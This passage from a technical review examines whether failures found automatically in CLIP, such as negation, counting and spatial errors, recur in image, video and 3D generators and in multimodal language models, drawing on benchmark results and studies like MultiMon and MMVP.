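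Later searches have found similar failures in CLIP. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, had a language model alter a true caption by a few words until CLIP preferred the false version. For a photograph of a baby on a bed, CLIP preferred a caption in which "a bed is sitting on a baby". An altered caption counts only if several language models, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, agree that its meaning has changed. This fixes one of MultiMon's weaknesses. Ahn and colleagues say that models built on CLIP inherit such weaknesses, but their measure of success involves only the encoders, so it doesn't test this claim.

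### What the generator receives

Kamath's decoder received only the single summary vector. Stable Diffusion receives much more, which is the main reason two prompts with nearly the same summary vector can still produce different pictures.

CLIP's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a start marker and an end marker. Stable Diffusion then repeats the end marker until the sequence has 77 positions, as *STEDiff* (2026) describes. "A man riding a bicycle" becomes one start marker, five words and 71 end markers. The encoder computes a vector, or state, for each position, and each state can depend only on that position and the ones before it. The first end marker is therefore the earliest position whose state can reflect the whole prompt. This state supplies the summary vector, and CLIP's training compares it with the image.

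Stable Diffusion's image model receives all 77 states, as a matrix C with one row per position. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 each row has 768 numbers, so the image model gets 77 times as many numbers as the summary vector holds. It uses them through cross-attention:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, with K = C·W_K and V = C·W_V

Q comes from the unfinished image, d is a scaling constant, and W_K and W_V are matrices that the image model learns in training. The softmax produces the weights, and each part of the image receives a weighted mixture of the 77 positions. Stable Diffusion XL receives a separate summary vector in addition to the sequence, but Podell and colleagues list no such input for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1.

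The prompts "a shelf with few books" and "a shelf with many books" have identical states for "a", "shelf" and "with" because the text up to that point is the same. The fourth word is "few" in one prompt and "many" in the other, so the states at that word can differ clearly even if the states at the end are almost the same. An image model could learn to use that difference.

Generators may not do so. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that CLIP's training shapes the states at the words only indirectly, so nothing ensures that they carry meaning in a usable form. Stable Diffusion also appears to rely mostly on the end markers. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the word states from one prompt and the end-marker states from another,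 using 3,000 pairs of prompts. The images mostly followed the prompt that supplied the end markers. For instance, given the words of "a brown chair" and the end markers of "a blue bird", the generator drew a brown bird, so the word states still had some influence.

Yi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The end markers carry information about the whole prompt, and in a short prompt they greatly outnumber the words. The second reason can't be the full explanation, because *STEDiff* found that a single end marker was enough to produce a similar image. *Padding Tone* (2025) hid everything except an end marker and scored how well the resulting images fit the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the full sequence, and Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.31, compared with 0.33. But CLIP itself produced those scores. If CLIP barely distinguishes "few books" from "many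 books", its score will barely fall when the picture has the wrong number of books, so the test is least sensitive to the failures that MultiMon finds.

The swapping experiment doesn't quite answer the question for mined pairs either. Yi and colleagues mostly combined prompts about unrelated objects, so the end markers and the word states described different things, and the image usually matched the end markers. In a mined pair, the end markers are nearly the same, so the word states are the main difference between the prompts and might have more influence on the image. One could test this by swapping only the word states within mined pairs and checking whether the number of books, or the position of the cat, changes with them.

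Recent work on Stable Diffusion's failures has moved from the summary vector to these individual states. *TIE* (2026) separates two kinds of error in models with CLIP text encoders: leaving out something the prompt asked for, and giving an attribute to the wrong object. It looks for warning signs of each inside the text encoder, before the generator makes an image. *ORCA* (2026) argues that the second kind of error occurs even though the text states contain the necessary information, because that information is in a form the image model hasn't learned to connect to the picture. It notes that such errors persist in newer generators that use T5 alongside CLIP. If *ORCA* is right, high CLIP similarity may be a good way to find prompts that generators get wrong without being the cause of the errors.

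## Do the same failures recur in image generators with other text encoders?

Most kinds of failure found automatically in CLIP also occur in generators with other text encoders, though a better encoder usually makes them less common. Negation has been the most persistent problem. Generators that encode prompts with large language models still tend to draw things the prompt rules out. There is much less evidence on whether the same individual prompts keep failing, and most of it comes from one small test that reran them.

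### Replaying CLIP's failures on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3

Tong and colleagues tried 27 of their CLIP-mined prompts on two image generators with other text encoders: DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder they described as proprietary. They judged the images by hand and found that 70.8% of the prompts failed on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3. The prompts covered absence ("a kitchen without refrigerator"), number ("a birthday cake with 7 candles"), position ("a cat lying outside a box"), who does what to whom ("a woman proposing to a man") and timing ("a runner is about to sprint").

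Neither percentage is possible with one verdict for each of the 27 prompts, since 18 out of 27 is 66.7% and 19 out of 27 is 70.4%. Getting 69.3% requires at least 75 verdicts, so there were presumably several images per prompt, but Tong and colleagues don't report how many. More images wouldn't make up for having only 27 prompts, so the interval of about 52% to 84% is still a reasonable guide to the uncertainty.

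The prompts also came from the figures in the first version of the paper, for which Tong and colleagues had picked out incorrect images. A random sample of mined prompts would probably have failed less often. The researchers did not rerun the prompts on the CLIP-based generators, so there is no repeat failure rate to compare with the 70%.

The replay had no control prompts either. It left out the other half of each mined pair, so we don't know whether a generator that got "a shelf with few books" wrong could draw "a shelf with many books". It's also hard to define a correct picture of "a slightly tall building", so some verdicts must have been largely subjective.

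OpenAI's technical report on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues), offers a rough substitute for a control. OpenAI tested the system on DrawBench, a set of prompts designed to expose common errors, and used a version of GPT-4 that takes images to judge the results. GPT-4 marked 70.4% of the images correct, so about 30% failed. The mined prompts failed more than twice as often. The true gap may be smaller, because the judges were different and GPT-4 was told not to nitpick. Still, the mined prompts seem to have been unusually hard for DALL-E 3.

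In the same report, Betker and colleagues suspect that "the T5 text encoder we used" causes DALL-E 3 to misspell words in its pictures. They scaled DALL-E 3 up from a smaller model that used the XXL version of T5, as DeepFloyd does. The two replays therefore probably tested the same alternative encoder, which may partly explain why their results are so close.

We also can't be sure that the mined prompts reached DALL-E 3's encoder in their original wording. A language model normally rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it, and Microsoft does this by default for every DALL-E 3 request on Azure. "A shelf with few books" might have reached the encoder as a paragraph about a rustic shelf in afternoon light. Tong and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

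Rewriting could have raised or lowered the failure rate. When Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the DrawBench prompts, the share of correct images rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. But in a UC Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, reported by The Decoder, rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The 69.3% figure is best read as a result for DALL-E 3 as people used it, possibly with rewriting.

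At least one of DALL-E 3's weaknesses has a cause outside the text encoder. Betker and colleagues trained it mostly on captions written by a model that was unreliable about where objects were. They blame this for DALL-E 3's trouble with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". So a prompt about position could fail on Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 for different reasons. CLIP may still have contributed to DALL-E 3's failures, because the captioning model received each image as a CLIP embedding.

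### Mining T5 directly

Tong and colleagues also ran the whole MultiMon search on T5 to look for failures that CLIP doesn't have. GPT-4 sorted the mined pairs into eight categories and wrote new pairs for each. On average, 77.3% of the new pairs passed the similarity test. The average for CLIP was about 71%, but the difference doesn't show that T5 is worse, because the same cosine similarity can mean something quite different in another encoder. Tong and colleagues used generated pictures to set the threshold for CLIP, and they report no such check for T5.

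Three of the eight categories closely match ones from CLIP: negation ("likes cats" and "doesn't like cats"), homonyms ("orange" as a color and as a fruit) and semantic roles (a knight fighting a dragon, or the reverse). A fourth is called "implicit vs explicit contexts", but its example, "There is no bird in the sky" and "The sky is filled with birds", would fit CLIP's category for absence and presence.

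Tong and colleagues call two categories unique to T5. One is pronoun ambiguity, as when changing "he" to "they" should also change the number of people. The other is "temporal differences", which shares its name with a CLIP category and differs only in its description. T5's category covers time of day, while CLIP's covers tense.

The remaining two categories make the count look more arbitrary. One covers hypothetical statements, such as "If I had a horse", and the other covers comparatives and superlatives. Neither has an obvious counterpart in CLIP's list, yet Tong and colleagues don't call them unique. The description printed for comparatives is about a car following a truck. It matches, word for word, the description of a spatial category from a separate search for CLIP failures relevant to self-driving, so we can't tell from it what GPT-4 found in T5.

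T5 may also have failures that are missing from its list. Quantifiers and numbers appear only in CLIP's list, but GPT-4 can only name patterns in the pairs it receives, and CLIP's own list changed when the caption collection did. A more direct check would be to compute T5 similarities for the pairs written for CLIP's categories, and CLIP similarities for the pairs written for T5's.

For the two supposedly unique categories, pronouns and time of day, Tong and colleagues show images for chosen prompts that DeepFloyd gets wrong and Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, gets right. Elsewhere they show DeepFloyd failing on "they are changing tires" and "a playground full of kids in the evening". This fits the idea that each encoder has some failures of its own, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence. Failure rates for both generators on all the pronoun and time-of-day prompts would have been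 much more convincing.

### Changing only the text encoder

DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL differ in much more than their text encoders. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) removed most of the other differences by training generators with 12 different text encoders but the same Stable Diffusion 2 design. They trained each generator for 800,000 steps on the same 46 million captioned images. They generated pictures for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, which labels each prompt with the skills it requires, and had GPT-4o score how well each picture matched its prompt, from 0 to 1.

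The table gives the results for four of the encoders. Mistral-7B is a language model, and bge-Gemma2 is a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

| Skill | CLIP | T5-XXL | Mistral-7B | bge-Gemma2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Actions | 0.655 | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
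| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| All prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

The encoder made a difference for every skill in the table, but the improvement wasn't concentrated in the areas where MultiMon found CLIP weakest. Moving from CLIP to T5 raised the negation score by 0.119, the same increase as in the overall score. Negation was also the lowest-scoring skill with each of the three other encoders.

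A generator's failures also depend on how it uses its encoder. The Mistral and Gemma figures come from averaging embeddings across all of each language model's layers. When Wang and colleagues used only Mistral's last layer, as was usual, the negation score was 0.524, well below T5's. The language model was the same in both cases, so a generator can fail on a distinction that its encoder represents somewhere in its layers.

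These results probably exaggerate CLIP's disadvantage on short prompts like MultiMon's. Wang and colleagues had a language model expand the test prompts into long descriptions, and CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. They name this limit and CLIP's smaller size (354 million parameters, against T5's 4.7 billion) as likely reasons for its low scores. *DiT-Air* (2025) found a different ranking with a newer type of image model. A CLIP variant in which the state at each word can also depend on later words scored best on most benchmarks, and T5-XXL generally scored lower.

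Part of the explanation may be that newer image models depend less on the encoder. Spingarn and colleagues stripped embeddings down to word meaning and position and still got good images from three generators, all of which use transformers as their image models. The stripped-down embeddings almost always failed in older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, which use a U-Net, a design based on convolutions. An AI judge rated the resulting image at least as good as the normal one only 0.2% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for XL.

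Spingarn and colleagues also compared a transformer and a U-Net with the same frozen T5 encoder on a synthetic benchmark. The stripped-down embeddings did at least as well as the full ones 68% of the time with the transformer and 26% with the U-Net. Wang and colleagues trained only U-Net generators, so replacing CLIP may help a current generator less than it helped theirs.

A generator can also use T5's embeddings poorly. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) adjusted them before they reached DeepFloyd's image model. For "a red book and a yellow vase", an automatic score of how well the picture matched the prompt rose from 0.44 to 0.91. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that some of DeepFloyd's errors come from the connection between T5 and the image model.

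### Which failures remain in current generators?

Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP text encoders, and FLUX.1 combines T5 with CLIP's summary vector, according to Spingarn and colleagues. Later generators increasingly use language models. The smaller versions of FLUX.2 use Qwen3, Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Gemma 2 (*oboro*, 2025), and Qwen-Image uses the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed how GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image encode prompts.

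Image generators still handle negation badly. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave generators pairs of prompts such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road". Three image-recognition models estimated how clearly the ambulance appeared in each picture, and the score is the estimate for the first prompt's picture minus the estimate for the second's. A perfect generator would score 1, and one that ignored the negation would score about 0. FLUX.2 scored 0.038, Qwen-Image 0.031 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 0.020.

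Two closed models did somewhat better than the open models. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had a similar lead on a smaller set. Midjourney v7, a successor to one of the generators in the original MultiMon study, did no better than the open models.

These scores make the generators look worse than they are, because the recognition models rarely gave a clear yes or no. The human check is easier to interpret. Gautam and colleagues had annotators look at pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image for 300 prompt pairs, without seeing the prompts. The annotators still saw the negated thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it. They counted 6.2% of the pairs as full successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic method. The annotators often disagreed. They didn't check the closed models, so we can't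 say how often GPT-Image-1.5 would fail by the same standard.

All three open models scored highest when the prompt expressed negation with an ordinary antonym, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and lowest when it used "no" or "not". This is probably because "dirty", unlike "not clean", names something to draw. It may also be why a rewritten prompt can succeed where the original fails.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven generator set-ups handle negated colors. It used prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear in both cases. The generators produced the requested color 85.0% of the time but avoided the excluded color only 31.3% of the time. If a cup's color were picked at random from the benchmark's ten, it would be non-red 90% of the time, so the generators would probably have done better if the prompt hadn't mentioned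 red at all.

Across colors, materials and spatial relations, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses CLIP, satisfied 44.1% of prompts with a single negated statement, while the much newer FLUX.2-dev satisfied 42.6% and FLUX.2-klein 29.0%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher because it is bad at drawing what a prompt describes, not because CLIP encodes negation better. It satisfied 36.1% of single positive statements, against 76.3% and 72.8% for the two FLUX.2 models. A generator that often gets "red" wrong will often get "non-red" right by accident. Rerunning negation prompts on a newer model could therefore show a higher failure rate even if the handling of "not" hadn't changed.

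Elfatairy and colleagues also tried replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to distinguish negated captions. Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs differed in a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the encoder's effect. Still, the result suggests that separating "red" and "not red" in the embeddings isn't enough if the image model hasn't learned to use the difference.

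**Attributes** are mostly no longer a problem in simple prompts, as the 85.0% for colors shows. They were never among CLIP's worst categories. In 2023, DALL-E 3 already scored 81.1% on a test of matching colors to the right objects, compared with 61.9% for Stable Diffusion XL.

Accuracy on **spatial relations** has improved but remains low. For left, right, above and below, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 9.6%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 22.5%, Qwen-Image 30.3% and FLUX.2-dev 37.2%, averaged over prompts with one to four positive or negated statements. Accuracy across these four models rises with the move from CLIP towards language models as text encoders, although the models also differ in size, training data and image model design. The scores are low partly because an image counted as correct only if every object and every statement was right. But even for a single positive statement, the eleven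 set-ups averaged 45.8% on "near" and "far from" and 41.7% on "in front of" and "behind".

**Counting** scores rose from 0.529 with CLIP to 0.745 with the best language model when Wang and colleagues changed the encoder, about the same improvement as for spatial relations. It is unclear how reliable these scores are, because they depend on GPT-4o detecting wrong counts. Betker and colleagues found that the earlier GPT-4 judge did no better than chance on counting prompts.

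**Who does what to whom** is harder to assess. The action scores in the table rise from 0.655 to 0.821, but a generator can draw many actions correctly just by giving each participant its usual role. Prompts that reverse the usual roles are the real test, and Betker and colleagues list a horse riding an astronaut among DALL-E 3's common failures. Spingarn and colleagues show newer generators correctly drawing "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box". But these are chosen examples, and neither arrangement of the boxes is more usual than the other, so we can't infer from them how often a current generator would wrongly draw the astronaut on top.

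Quantifiers and tense were among CLIP's worst categories, but none of these benchmarks has a separate category for either, so they don't show whether a current generator would correctly draw "a shelf with few books" or "a couple who are about to get married".

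## Do CLIP's text failures recur in video and 3D generators?

Some of CLIP's text failures also appear in video and 3D generators, but the direct evidence is a few selected examples from 2023. Current video generators still do badly at counting, spatial relations and negation. Several of them encode prompts with models other than CLIP, so CLIP can't explain all of these failures.

### The examples from 2023

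Tong and colleagues tried MultiMon's prompts on the video generator VideoFusion and the 3D generator Shap-E. VideoFusion produced a turbine that turns when it should be at rest, and a car that drives on when the prompt was "a car stops for red light". Shap-E produced a dining table with eight chairs instead of four, and a stop sign instead of a yield sign. The traffic examples came from a version of the search that the researchers steered towards self-driving.

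They ran both prompts of a pair and selected one wrong output, as they did for their still-image examples. They didn't measure a failure rate for video or 3D, so they have no figure to compare with the 80% they found for still images.

Some of the examples are also debatable. The car that ignores the red light is in the background, and another car stopping would still satisfy the prompt. The turbine pair seems to belong to the action-and-state category, in which only 41.5% of GPT-4's pairs passed the CLIP threshold, so CLIP may not confuse these two prompts. Most footage of wind turbines probably shows them turning, so a video generator might learn to make them turn regardless of the rest of the prompt.

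### From CLIP to a 3D object

Shap-E depends more heavily on CLIP's text embedding than Stable Diffusion does. *Shap·E* (Jun and Nichol, 2023) trains a diffusion model to turn text into 1,024 vectors, which become the weights of a small network that computes a 3D object's shape and color at any point in space. The diffusion model receives the prompt as a single token containing CLIP's text embedding, whereas Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each of 77 token positions. If CLIP gives "four chairs" and "eight chairs" nearly the same embedding, Shap-E has no other information to distinguish them. Kamath and colleagues could recover only 3% of prompts like "two cats" from such an embedding, so it is not surprising that Shap-E generates extra chairs.

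But a shortage of captioned 3D objects is another good explanation for Shap-E's failures. Jun and Nichol had already reported that Shap-E often produces the wrong number of objects when the prompt asks for more than two, and that it struggles to give different attributes to different objects. They blame this shortage, as they had several million objects and 120,000 captions written by human labelers, far fewer than the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP.

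They also compared Shap-E with Point-E, an earlier model that generates point clouds. The two text-to-3D models had the same training data and base model size, and both received the prompt as a single CLIP embedding. For some prompts, the models consistently produced visibly different objects, so the embedding evidently doesn't determine the result on its own, even when the training data are the same. Retraining Shap-E with a different text encoder would show how much of the counting problem comes from CLIP.

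### From an image model to a video model

The turbine prompt's failure is harder to trace because we don't know for certain which video model Tong and colleagues ran. They obtained VideoFusion through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The page for one model there, ModelScope's *Text-to-video-synthesis Model in Open Domain*, cites both the VideoFusion paper and the technical report on ModelScopeT2V, which has a different design. If they used this model, the turbine video may have come from ModelScopeT2V.

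In VideoFusion, Luo and colleagues treat each frame as a mixture of a base frame and a difference from it. A pretrained image decoder from DALL-E 2 handles the base frame, and a smaller network handles the differences. Both use CLIP's image embedding of the central frame, which a separate network called the prior predicts from the caption.

This design would have trouble with "at rest" even if CLIP's text encoder were perfect. The central frame of a video looks much the same whether the turbine is turning or not, so the frame's embedding can carry little information about motion. Even if the prior encodes the caption correctly, it may have no good way to convey the distinction through that embedding.

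ModelScopeT2V inherits more directly from an image generator. Wang and colleagues added time layers to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and set those layers' outputs to zero at the start of training. Before any video training, the model produces sensible frames that don't fit together, much as if Stable Diffusion had generated each one separately. It therefore starts with all of Stable Diffusion's failures and keeps any that later training doesn't correct.

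ModelScopeT2V applies the prompt to each frame through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion does to a single image. The layers that handle time receive no text directly, so a phrase like "at rest" can affect them only through the prompt's effect on the frames. Wang and colleagues also used an eighth of their GPUs to keep training on captioned images, so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned from them. This probably also helped preserve some of the image model's mistakes.

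### Objects with several faces

Some 3D methods use an image generator as a critic. DreamFusion, a system from 2022, popularized the technique, called score distillation. The software starts with a rough shape and renders it from a random camera position. It adds noise to this picture, and the image model predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the prompt. The difference between the predicted and the added noise indicates how to change the picture to fit the prompt better:

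change in shape ∝ −(predicted noise − added noise) × ∂picture/∂shape

The last factor converts a change in the picture into a change in the shape. The software repeats this from many camera positions until the shape settles. Jun and Nichol report that DreamFusion needs about 12 GPU-hours per object, compared with 13 seconds for Shap-E. Only the image model interprets the prompt, so if it ignores "four" in "four chairs", nothing else in the process will correct the number.

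The best-documented failure that these methods inherit is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god. An animal may come out with a second face on the back of its head. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) gives the example of a peacock. When the prompt specifies the back view, the image model draws the front, which is more common in its training data. So whenever the camera is behind the peacock, the image model pushes the shape towards having a second front.

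*Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Hong, Ahn and Kim, 2023) also traces the problem to the image model's bias. DreamFusion tried to fix it by adding "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt according to the camera position. The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) reports that this helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024) attributes the problem to complex prompts as well as rare viewpoints in the training data. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) still names viewpoint bias in the training images as a key cause.

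The optimization makes this bias worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image model draws a peacock from the front 70% of the time, from the side 20% and from the back 10%. Ordinary sampling would still produce some back views, but software that looks for the most likely picture at each camera position separately would choose the front every time. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) argues that score distillation does essentially this, and reduces the problem by rewarding variety between views.

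Changing the image model helps too. *Dream-in-Style* (2024) inherits the Janus problem from Stable Diffusion, and shows cases where adding MVDream, which generates several views of an object together, reduces it. The image model and the way the software uses it therefore both seem to matter, but it is hard to say how much each contributes, partly because the errors are difficult to count. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) relied on people to inspect the objects by eye because there was no good automatic detector.

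The Janus problem is strong evidence that 3D methods inherit failures from image models, but it isn't evidence about CLIP's text encoder. Even if the encoder represents "back view" correctly, an image model trained on few pictures of peacocks from behind might still generate the front.

### Errors that a still picture can't show

Like the turbine confusion, some other confusions MultiMon found may be visible only in video. Its pairs include "a person slowly stirring a pot" and "a person quickly mixing ingredients in a pot", and a car driving "at a leisurely pace" and one "speeding down the road". A photograph may not show the difference in speed, so tests on still images will tend to underestimate how much these confusions matter.

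A search of photo captions will also miss many video-specific failures, because a photo caption rarely describes a sequence of events. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) tested prompts in which something has to happen late in the clip. In one, a wave washes a sandcastle flat. The video generator Mochi produced a good beach and sandcastle, but the wave never came. Mochi failed on 49.5% of such prompts.

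Kang and Zwicker argue that a failed video is usually a good video of an easier prompt. They deleted the late event from one prompt in each of eight categories and generated videos from the shortened prompts. According to an AI judge, all eight videos showed the simpler scene. The same check would be useful for the turbine. If "a wind turbine" and "a wind turbine at rest" both produce a turning turbine, the words "at rest" probably have no effect.

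Prompts that involve negation or counting are also harder to satisfy in video. Kang and Lin (2026) report in *NEGATE* that objects the prompt excludes often appear in later frames even when they are absent at first. Their prompts include "a ski slope after snowfall, with no ski tracks appearing". The number of objects can change during a clip, so *When Numbers Speak* (2026) checks the count in every frame and separately measures how stable the count is. A video that shows three dogs for half its length and four for the rest would score 50% for "three dogs".

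### How do current video generators perform?

CLIP now has a smaller role in video generation. Mochi and CogVideoX encode prompts with T5. HunyuanVideo and Step-Video-T2V combine CLIP with a language model, according to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025).

**Negation** is still a problem for all three generators that Kang and Lin tested. On their 400 prompts, an AI judge found violations in 36% of Mochi's videos, 38% of CogVideoX's and 44% of HunyuanVideo's. HunyuanVideo is the only one of the three with a CLIP component, but the generators differ in too many other ways to attribute its higher violation rate to CLIP.

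Video generators don't necessarily handle negation better than image generators, even though these rates look much better than the 87.3% of still pictures in which Gautam and colleagues' annotators saw the negated object. Kang and Lin's prompts include "a dog that is not aggressive", which almost any video of a dog would satisfy. Some failures were also due to chance. When Kang and Zwicker reran Mochi on negation prompts it had failed, 25.0% of the new videos succeeded.

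**Counting** is among video generators' weakest skills. *VARI* (2026) raised one generator's counting score from 23.2 to 26.9 out of 100 on T2V-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts with several elements. *VTok* (2026) reports that an older generator, Video-LaViT, scored 32.4% on a different counting test. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, also places counting and precise positioning among the weakest areas of even the best models.

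**Spatial relations and actions** score higher in the *VARI* results. The original generator scored 53.1 for spatial relations, 69.3 for actions and 60.6 for interactions, but only 40.3 for motion, which includes whether the right object moves in the right direction. In *Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026), CogVideoX fails to make a robot roll towards a cone, and Wan2.2 puts a deer beside a fox instead of making the deer jump away. These are chosen examples, but they show how an error in a spatial relation can appear as an error of movement in video.

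Kang and Zwicker provide some evidence that the text encoder often doesn't cause these failures. They tested unusual combinations, such as a snowy beach, and measured the distance between the encoder's representations of the full prompt and an easier version. This distance predicted failures no better than chance, whereas prompts with a small distance should fail more often if the encoder were losing the unusual part. Making the prompt steer the video more strongly also cut Mochi's failure rate on these prompts from 47.2% to 29.7%. The encoder must have preserved the unusual part in many of the failed cases, since Mochi could draw it when the text had more influence.

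They had more success with a measure taken from the video model itself, which they call demand:

demand = average of ‖ε(p) − ε(p°)‖ / ‖ε(p) − ε(∅)‖

Here ε is the noise the model predicts, p is the full prompt, p° is the easier version and ∅ is no prompt. The average covers the first quarter of the denoising steps. A low value means the difficult part of the prompt barely changes the prediction. On average, failed prompts had lower demand than successful ones for unusual combinations and late events, but higher demand for negation.

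The negation result is not evidence against erroneous agreement. The easier version of "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" is "a highway at sunset", which doesn't mention vehicles. A model that treats "no vehicles" as "vehicles" would react strongly to the added words and draw vehicles. Comparing the prompt with "a highway at sunset with vehicles" would be a better test, and it would match the pairs that MultiMon looks for.

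Kang and Zwicker found that demand measured on one video generator predicted a second generator's failures about as well as demand measured on the second generator itself. This suggests that the same prompts tend to be difficult for different generators. But the correlations between demand and failure were small, so they don't show how many individual failures the generators share.

### The same prompts on images and video

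*GenAI-Bench* (2024) comes closest to directly comparing an image generator with its video descendant. It collected human ratings for six image generators and four video generators on the same 800 prompts. These included Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ModelScope's video generator, which Wang and colleagues built from it. Negation was the hardest skill overall, and the video generators scored significantly lower than the image generators. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) reports the same gap on 527 prompts.

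These averages could mean that ModelScopeT2V inherited Stable Diffusion's failures or that it developed new ones. Distinguishing between the two would require comparing the ratings prompt by prompt.

There is even less comparable evidence for 3D. *Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment* (2025) provides 360 prompts, including spatial relations such as "a butterfly on a flower" and interactions such as "a dog barking at a cat". Running these prompts on both a 3D method and the image model that guides it would show which errors the 3D method inherits and which it adds.

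## Do failures of CLIP's image encoder recur in multimodal language models?

Failures of CLIP's image encoder recur in multimodal language models for some visual details but not for others. Models built on CLIP do badly on the image pairs that CLIP confuses, and they tend to misidentify the same objects as CLIP. But they can often tell left from right in photographs where CLIP can't, and many of their errors concern details that the encoder did capture. Most direct comparisons with CLIP involve models from 2023 and 2024.

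### Questions about CLIP-blind pairs

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which introduced CLIP-blind pairs. These are pairs of images with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. The researchers found them in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 300 simple questions about differences between the images in 150 pairs, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

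Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, or about 92% of the pairs if their errors were independent. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, answered 38.7% of the pairs correctly, LLaVA-1.5 answered 24.7%, and the original LLaVA answered 6.0%. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than chance.

A model can score worse than chance on pairs by giving the same answer for both images, which makes one answer right and the other wrong. When Li and colleagues tested a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, it answered 61.7% of the questions correctly but only 25.3% of the pairs. It therefore got exactly one answer right in about 73% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

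We would expect identical answers if the encoder gave the language model nearly the same input for both images. But a language model that tends to answer "yes" would also produce them, whatever the encoder did. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both use a frozen CLIP encoder, yet LLaVA-1.5 scored four times as high at the same image resolution. LLaVA-1.5 has a different connector, a newer language model and more training data, so at least one of these differences must have a large effect on the score.

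The researchers tried to rule out the language model as the cause by swapping the order of the two options. GPT-4V's score hardly changed (from 38.7% to 40.3%), and numbering the options instead of lettering them also made little difference. These results show that GPT-4V wasn't simply favoring one position, but they don't establish that the encoder is at fault, because a language model could also overlook a detail that the encoder had captured.

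MMVP also has no control questions about image pairs that CLIP tells apart. The volunteers' scores show that MMVP's questions are easy for people, but the models might have done almost as badly on similar questions about any two photographs.

### The correlation between CLIP's scores and the models' scores

GPT-4 sorted the MMVP questions into nine visual patterns. To test CLIP on the same patterns, the researchers rewrote some of the questions as captions and added more until each pattern had 15 pairs of captioned images. CLIP passes a pair if it matches both images to the right captions. The table shows how many pairs two versions of OpenAI's CLIP passed. The two versions have the same design but take images of different sizes.

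| Pattern | Typical question | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way is the dog facing? | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Presence of specific features | Is a certain element in the image? | 2 | 3 |
| State and condition | Is the flag blowing in the wind? | 3 | 6 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects are there? | 3 | 3 |
| Position and relations | Where is one object relative to another? | 2 | 1 |
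| Color and appearance | What color is the object? | 8 | 3 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | What physical features does the object have? | 3 | 5 |
| Text | What does the sign say? | 1 | 1 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where was the camera? | 2 | 5 |

CLIP's scores on the nine patterns correlated with those of both multimodal models, at 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP. Both models use CLIP-type encoders, and the paper takes the correlations as evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over.

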